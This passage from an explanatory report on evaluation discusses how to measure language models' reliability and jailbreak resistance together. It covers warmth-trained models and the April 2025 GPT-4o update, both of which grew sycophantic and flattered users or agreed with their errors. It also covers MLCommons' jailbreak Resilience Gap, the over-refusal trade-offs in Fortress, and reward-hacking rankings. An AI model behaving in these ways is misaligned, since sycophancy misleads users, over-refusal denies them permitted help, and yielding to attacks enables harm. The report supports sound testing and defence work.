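The warm version of Qwen-32B is the clearest case. Its knowledge score rose slightly and its arithmetic and refusal scores hardly changed, but its error rate on plain questions rose by nearly 10 points. When the user was sad and mistaken, it was wrong half the time. A developer who looked only at the three benchmarks would have had no reason not to release it. This is good evidence that reliability can fall while capability and refusal scores stay about the same.

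The result is less clear for other models. GPT-4o lost 2.1 points on MMLU, which is more than sampling error would explain, although Ibrahim and colleagues treat Llama-8B's drop on that benchmark as the only exception. Only Mistral-Small's error rate rose by more than 10 points on plain questions, so the abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is also a misleading summary.

#### What the controls rule out

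Any additional training might have harmed the models, so the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 percentage points lower than those of the original models. The cold models were more accurate than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of them.

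The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The cold control therefore makes warmth the likely cause, but it does not show which part of warmth is responsible, because sympathy, informality and validation all changed together.

A warm system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect. On plain questions, it raised Qwen-32B's error rate by 4 points and lowered Llama-70B's by about the same amount. When users also stated a wrong belief, Qwen-32B's error rate rose by 9 points and Llama-70B's hardly changed. An airline that adds a line about being friendly to its assistant's system prompt would need to test that assistant, because neither result predicts the effect on another model.

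#### What remains unexplained

The unchanged AdvBench scores show that warmth training did not make the models much more willing to grant harmful requests. But the tests did not combine those requests with sadness, flattery or repeated persuasion, so the scores provide little evidence about how well the models resist misuse under social pressure. Warmth training did make the models decline fewer medical questions. The original Llama-70B declined 633 of 14,000 and the warm version only 50, with a similar fall for Llama-8B. If a model wrongly answers a medical question it used to decline, its AdvBench score does not change.

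The researchers suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, and that models learn to associate kindness with softened truth from human writing. Alternatively, raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during earlier training. The warmth training used no reward model, but all five models had already been trained as assistants, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might prevent the problem.

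### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also released a model that passed its tests and then gave way to users. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

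OpenAI first explained why a GPT‑4o update had made the model sycophantic in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update combined several changes, including one that rewarded the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

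The GPT-4o update's results "generally looked good" in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B trial, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful help. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process did not test for it.

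Some expert testers who talked to the model before release said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for. OpenAI had to weigh their concerns against good numbers. It released the update because trial users responded positively, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B trial was a poor check for this fault because it measured whether users liked the replies, which is also what the thumbs-up reward had trained the model to achieve. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that people who rate replies to their own questions may share a misconception in the question and prefer a reply that agrees with it. This would apply to ChatGPT users, who rate replies to their own messages, but Shapira and colleagues present it as a conjecture they have not tested.

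OpenAI promised to change how it approves releases:

- Problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, can block a release. Indirect measurements or testers' judgement are sufficient grounds, even if an A/B trial goes well.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight, and some versions go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
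- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and describes their known limitations.

The case supports the view that reward signals can cause sycophancy, but it rests on one company's account of its own mistake. OpenAI published no error rates and no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is impossible to tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed or whether factual accuracy fell along with the change in tone.

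### Causes in the model and causes in the test

Training can cause a model to fail, and a test may not detect the weakness. The first problem requires retraining the model, and the second requires a better test. To separate the two, a tester can first change only the questions, then change only the model.

The warmth experiment changed both the model and the questions. The original Qwen-32B was wrong on 17.3 per cent of plain questions. Adding sadness and a wrong belief to the questions raised its error rate by 5.9 percentage points, and warmth training raised it by 9.7 points on the plain questions. Doing both raised it by 33.4 points, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Warmth training raised Llama-8B's error rate by only 0.2 points on plain questions, but the combined increase was 19.4 points. Of the five models, only Mistral-Small had a combined increase smaller than the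 sum. A developer who had tested the original model on the altered questions and the warm model on the plain ones would have badly underestimated the risk for the other four.

Benchmarks usually leave out the later turns of a conversation and users who resist correction, both of which might expose such a weakness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with users who seemed either open or closed to disagreement. The models agreed inappropriately in 34.2 per cent of replies to users who seemed closed to it, compared with 14.0 per cent for users who seemed open.

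Deployed assistants may also have information about the user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. It rose for all 14 models, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the extra text was not the cause. The users were synthetic and the profiles unusually explicit, so the figures measure sensitivity to a profile, not how often the problem occurs in practice. Still, an operator that stores customer profiles should include them in its tests.

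The format of the answer may matter too. MMLU is multiple-choice, while the questions on which the warm models did worse required open-ended replies. A model that only has to pick a letter has little opportunity to comfort the user. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open which features of a task bring out the loss of accuracy. Asking the same questions in both formats would be a simple way to test whether format is one of them.

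Familiar questions can also hide a weakness. If a fact appeared many times in training, a model may give the same answer on every run, and Huang and Zhang found that objections moved models much less on dilemmas where their answers were stable. A benchmark of well-known facts may therefore test models where they are least likely to give way. The airline's refund rule is probably nowhere in the model's training text. The assistant gets it only from a line in the system prompt, which a customer can contradict in the next message.

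## Assessing reliability and misuse-resistance together

Suppose the airline's assistant gives acceptable replies to 95 per cent of ordinary questions and safe replies to 70 per cent of jailbreak attempts. The airline can't use the 25-point difference to measure how much the attacks worsened the assistant's replies, because the two tests used different prompts and probably different graders. The model might have handled the requests in the jailbreak test badly even without an attack.

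A paired design deals with this problem. The tester sends each request twice, once in plain wording and once with an attack applied, and has the same grader label both replies.

### MLCommons' Resilience Gap

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, used a paired design for version 0.5 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2025. They tested 39 openly available text models, which they did not name, on the same prompts with and without attacks. The 1,200 prompts came from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and covered 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy violations and self-harm. They applied every attack in their collection to every prompt. Each test was one English message and one reply. A single language model graded the replies. It was also given the original prompt so that it could recognize the request even when an attack had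 disguised it.

The plain half of the test measures how dependably a model handles hazardous requests from people who do not try to get around its rules. This is one part of reliability, but it does not show whether the model answers ordinary questions well.

The main result is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain prompts − share of safe replies under attack

Across the 39 models, the share of safe replies fell by about 19.8 percentage points, from 79.89 to 60.07 per cent. The drop was similar for 11 of the 12 hazards. For sexual content, the share fell by only 6.4 points, but it started lowest, at 59.3 per cent.

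MLCommons also grades each model by comparing its share of unsafe replies with a reference model's. "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share, "Fair" up to 3 times, and "Poor" anything worse. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade under attack than on plain prompts, with 29 dropping by one grade and six by two. Under attack, no model's score improved and none received a grade above Good.

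The thresholds on the results page imply that the reference model gave unsafe replies to about 15 per cent of plain prompts. A model could therefore give unsafe replies to 23 per cent of them and still be graded Good. Goel and colleagues intend the grade to describe how competitive a model currently is, which is different from whether it is safe enough for a particular use.

#### What a small gap can mean

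The gap is a difference, so it leaves out the level from which a model started. Four hypothetical models illustrate the problem.

| Model | Safe, plain prompts | Safe, under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| B | 45% | 42% | 3 points |
| C | 98% | 70% | 28 points |
| D, which refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Models A and B have the same gap, although B is unsafe more than half the time. C has by far the largest gap but is much safer than B under attack. D has the best result but is useless. Goel and colleagues suggest that organizations set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard before they release a model. A minimum share of safe replies under attack would be a better condition, because B would fail it.

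The attacked score is also an average over attacks. It reflects one attack picked at random, but a real attacker can try several and needs only one to work. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that version 0.5 does not assess risk. Their average also depends on which attacks they included, since weak attacks shrink the gap. All but one of the attacks cut at least one model's safe replies by more than 30 points, while the weakest had almost no effect overall.

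### Version 1.0

In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026. That version appeared in October, when Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, with results for eight named open-weight models. They used 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They left out the specialized advice hazard because the safety standard requires only a disclaimer for such advice, and someone who uses a jailbreak already ignores disclaimers.

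Unsafe replies rose from 11.08 per cent on plain prompts to 18.65 per cent under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was much larger in version 0.5, but Maple and colleagues warn against treating the decrease as progress because the models, prompts, attacks and grader all changed.

The average also describes none of the models well. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the result for version 0.5. If the overall figure weights all eight models equally, the five larger ones must have had a mean gap of about −0.5 points. Three of them (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain prompts, and GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. The figure for the smaller models may be somewhat too high, because the team used one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, when generating and selecting attacks.

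With only 264 plain prompts per model, a typical score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so GPT-OSS's gap could easily be due to chance. Results for individual hazards are based on even less evidence.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
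| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

The plain result for violent crimes comes from 192 replies, of which three were unsafe.

Maple and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the attacks work. Models refuse plain requests about violence and weapons most often, so attacks that disguise these requests have the most refusals to overcome. This is plausible, but the attacked scores would also look alike if the grader misclassified a similar share of odd-looking replies as unsafe in every hazard category.

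The choice of prompts may have widened the gap too. The team first ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew unsafe replies from at least two. It then ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had replied safely, and two reviewers chose from the top 75 for each hazard. As a result, most models had handled each final prompt safely in its original wording. Harmless rewording might also have produced more unsafe replies, since Rabanser and colleagues found that paraphrases alone can reduce accuracy. A third condition, with each request reworded but no attack applied, would separate the effect of the attack from that of rewording.

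### How grader errors affect the gap

The paired design uses the same grader in both conditions, but that grader may make more mistakes in one than in the other. For version 0.5, Goel and colleagues checked candidate graders on 921 examples with the attacks applied. The grader they chose passed 17.1 per cent of unsafe replies and failed 29.7 per cent of safe ones. MLCommons describes these error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

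The paper does not correct the results for these errors, but the arithmetic is short. If t is the true share of safe replies, the grader should pass 70.3 per cent of those and 17.1 per cent of the rest:

observed safe share = 0.703t + 0.171(1 − t) = 0.171 + 0.532t

This assumes that each rate is a share of the replies with that true label. The rates cannot be shares of all 921 examples, because one rejected candidate passed unsafe replies at a rate of 84.8 per cent and another failed safe replies at a rate of 75.9 per cent. The unsafe and safe replies would then add up to more than 100 per cent of the examples.

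Under attack, the grader passed 60.07 per cent of replies as safe, which gives a true safe share, t, of about 81 per cent. The formula fails on plain prompts, where the grader passed 79.89 per cent. At the published error rates, it should have passed only 70.3 per cent even if every reply had been safe. Those rates therefore cannot hold for the plain replies, which isn't surprising, since the team measured them on material altered by attacks.

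The size of the gap depends on what one assumes instead. In each row below, the grader makes no mistakes on plain replies.

| Assumed errors under attack | True safe share under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20 points |
| Both published rates | 81% | −1 point |
| Misses 17.1% of unsafe replies, no false alarms | 52% | 28 points |

These are illustrations, not limits. The second row is not good evidence that the attacks had no effect, because rates that are wrong for one half of the data may be wrong for the other half too. The calculation shows only that the size of the gap is uncertain.

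The same check gives a stranger result for version 1.0, whose grader passed 16.4 per cent of unsafe replies and failed 37.9 per cent of safe ones in calibration. At those rates, it would label at most 62.1 per cent of replies safe, even if every reply were safe. Yet it labelled 88.9 per cent safe on plain prompts and 81.4 per cent under attack. Even for role-play and templates, the most successful category of attack, it labelled only 35.7 per cent of replies unsafe, below the 37.9 per cent minimum those rates imply. The calibration rates therefore cannot apply to the benchmark's replies in either condition.

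The mismatch probably comes from the calibration set, which contained 859 replies based on only 15 prompts and lacked two of the attacks. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies and agreed well on which were unsafe (a reliability of 0.88), but one person labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues found that the labels varied more with the model that wrote the reply than with the person judging it, so they plan to use a wider range of models next time.

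They argue that the grader is stable enough for grades, because comparing each model with a reference partly cancels the errors common to all models. But they note that errors may differ between models and attacks, so a model that writes unusual replies could lose a grade for its style.

### Why over-refusal belongs in the test

Maple and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the negative gaps. A model may not understand the disguised request, the grader may not understand the reply, or the model may recognize the attack and refuse. Such refusals may reflect good security, but a developer can also produce them by training a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has perfect misuse-resistance, and neither version of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark would penalize it.

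Even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people, because honest users greatly outnumber attackers. The airline's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, of which ten are attempts to get harmful instructions. If a stricter filter blocks five more of those attempts but also turns away 1 per cent of honest customers, the airline loses about 100 legitimate conversations a day. That loss might be worthwhile if the blocked instructions could kill many people, but not if the filter only prevents rude jokes.

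Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark has more than 1,000 expert-written adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless request. It gives every model a risk score and an over-refusal score, both from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark reported a clear trade-off between the two scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 14 for risk and 22 for over-refusal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 66 and 1.

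Those models are old, so their scores are of little use for judging current products, but they show why one number is not enough. The leaderboard ranks models by risk and puts over-refusal in parentheses, so a model that refused every request would rank first.

A fuller test would have four conditions.

| | Plain wording | With an attack applied |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Does the model refuse? | Does it still refuse? |
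| Harmless request | Does it help? | Does it still help? |

MLCommons tests the top row. Testing the bottom right cell would show whether a model responds to what the user wants or only to the form of the message. Maple and colleagues may test that cell in future, and they expect that refusing prompts with known jailbreak features will do little harm to useful work. That seems reasonable for encoded text, which few honest customers send, but less convincing for role-play, because teachers and novelists also ask models to play characters.

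### Whether good scores go together

If models that did well on one test always did well on the others, testers could save money by running only the cheapest. Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general ability and the computation used to train them. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as safer without having done any separate safety work.

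Resistance to jailbreaks does not seem to follow that pattern. The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak link between capability and robustness. Davies reports its R² as 0.097, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Conley and Chang likewise conclude that single-message and multi-turn tests measure "overlapping but distinct" properties.

Comparisons of other safety measures are also mixed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the company Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. But OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task). A buyer could therefore choose a different model depending on which result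 they read, though one example cannot establish how strongly the measures correlate.

Correlation across models is also a weak guide to a particular purchase. When many models are tested, ranging from very poor to excellent, the correlation can be high even if the measures rank the best five differently, and an airline is probably choosing among those five.

#### Movement in both directions

Goel and colleagues propose studying the question within one model by counting the replies that change from safe to unsafe under attack and those that change from unsafe to safe. If a model gives 80 safe replies to 100 plain prompts and 60 under attack, its Resilience Gap is 20 points, whether the attack turned 20 safe replies unsafe and changed nothing else, or turned 35 safe replies unsafe and 15 unsafe replies safe.

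They interpret more movement in both directions as a sign that ordinary safety and resistance to attacks are separate characteristics. In their results, every attack except the most effective one made at least one model safer overall. This supports their decision to grade the two separately, but it doesn't prove that they are independent, because a model that fails to understand a disguised request will also give more safe replies.

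Random variation and grader errors would change some labels in both directions even without an attack. A tester should therefore send every plain prompt twice and count how many labels change between runs. Only changes beyond that number are evidence of the attack's effect.

### Two other joint designs

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, publishes evaluations that report performance and security results together. In September 2025, it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on tasks such as coding and science, and on resistance to jailbreaking and agent hijacking. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Performance scores alone would not have shown buyers this difference.

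CAISI's approach covers much more of what a model does than MLCommons' benchmark does. But CAISI tests performance and security on different tasks, so its results do not show how much an attack changes a model's handling of the same request. An operator would benefit from both approaches because they measure different things.

#### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

A fixed benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them pass nearly every question. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, cite two models that scored 91.3 and 90.4 per cent on a science benchmark but were more than 20 points apart on a harder version. As an alternative, they propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which searches for prompts that a model passes about half the time.

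It uses the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 in a book on intelligence and attainment tests:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the difficulty of the prompt. If the two are equal, the model passes half the time. If its ability is 2 units higher than the difficulty, it passes 88 per cent of the time. A prompt that a model always passes shows only that θ is well above β, so prompts near the halfway point give the most precise estimate.

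Wang and colleagues set up separate scales for refusing harmful requests, avoiding over-refusal, following instructions and resisting sycophancy over several turns. To build a scale, they combine simple requests with features that make them harder, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection. Nine reference models then try each prompt 40 times to establish its difficulty. A new model is tested only on prompts that are informative about it. If the existing prompts are all too easy or too hard, a search program creates new ones near the model's boundary, and the reference models also try these to place them on the same scale.

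The same procedure therefore covers usefulness, reliability under pressure and misuse-resistance. However, the four scales are not interchangeable, so a score of 2 for refusing harmful requests does not mean the same as a 2 for avoiding over-refusal. Wang and colleagues leave how to combine categories for later work.

The method also assumes that one number can represent a model's ability within a category. Earlier results cast doubt on this. Huang and Zhang found almost no correlation between how readily models gave way to a stated opinion and how readily they gave way to a simple challenge. A single sycophancy score would therefore combine two different weaknesses, and could hide the one an attacker would exploit.

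Prompts near the boundary are good for comparing models, but they do not measure how often a model fails in use. The airline would still need to sample its own traffic, and a security tester would still need to search for the worst failures.

### A profile or a single grade

Averaging these measures into one score lets a strength in one area offset a dangerous weakness in another. Suppose the airline compares two assistants.

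| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies to ordinary questions | 95% | 85% | 80% |
| Correct answers kept under pushback | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Harmful requests refused under attack | 60% | 88% | 80% |
| Harmless requests accepted | 99% | 86% | 80% |
| Average | 86% | 86% | |

The averages are equal, but two in five attacks on A succeed. A profile with a separate minimum for each measure rules out A. The airline should set each minimum according to the harm that kind of failure would cause. A profile can also include quantities that can't sensibly be averaged with the others, such as the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

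One published minimum for misuse-resistance is FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out attacks that a leading model should withstand (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026).

Minimums work badly when the measurements are imprecise. If a good model has a 5 per cent chance of falling below each of ten minimums through measurement error, and the measurements are independent, it will fail at least one 40 per cent of the time. The tester can reduce this risk by using larger samples or by repeating a test when the result is close to the minimum. Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results for individual hazards because they could not yet attach reliable margins of error. This was responsible, but it means a buyer cannot assemble a detailed profile of a model from the group's benchmark.

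A single grade is easy to compare and to put into a contract. MLCommons wants its benchmarks to inform purchasers as well as developers, and few purchasers will study a dozen percentages with confidence intervals. Goel and colleagues also argue that companies have little commercial reason to improve security unless customers can see the result. A broad grade may even be less misleading than a precise percentage when the grader makes as many mistakes as theirs did.

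People who have to act quickly may also need a single rating. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for rating individual jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The four scores combine into one rating from low to critical, which helps a company decide what to fix first. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

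In that draft, the first score sets a floor and a ceiling for the others, so an easy, widely applicable jailbreak cannot get a high rating if it gives attackers nothing new. A whole model's grade could similarly be the lowest grade in its profile. Assistant A would then receive the grade for its weak refusals, and the airline could look up the separate results to see why. This would keep most of the convenience of a single grade without letting good answers about baggage offset harmful ones.

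### How long the results remain valid

A profile describes one version of a system with one set of settings. Goel and colleagues recommend testing again when the model is updated, people use the system differently, or a new class of attack appears. Earlier results show that changing a model or its settings can have large effects. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, training for warmth raised error rates while refusal scores stayed about the same, and OpenAI's 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic within days of its release.

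Operators should record enough detail to know what they tested. Goel and colleagues list the versions of the prompts and grader, the hardware and software, the model version, the attack settings, and a timestamped log of every prompt and reply. For the airline, the record should also include the system prompt, the filters, the connected tools and the reasoning setting. A provider may change a hosted model without the customer's involvement, so the record should give the exact version if the provider offers one.

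The best retest is another paired design, in which the airline runs the old and new versions on the same prompts and the same grader labels all the replies. If the airline instead compares a new score with one from last year's report, it could mistake a change of grader for a change in the model. If the old version is no longer available, the tester can at least put its saved replies through the new grader.

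Small retests miss important changes. A tester needs about 1,050 independent replies from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5 to 8 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A check with 50 prompts would detect a very large rise but probably not this one, which would give the airline 300 more bad conversations a day.

The two kinds of result also go out of date for different reasons. A reliability result can remain valid for as long as the system and its users stay much the same, but a newly published jailbreak can suddenly make a misuse-resistance result obsolete, even if the airline has changed nothing. The airline could therefore rerun its reliability tests after each change to the assistant or its customers' habits, and also rerun its attack tests on a regular schedule.
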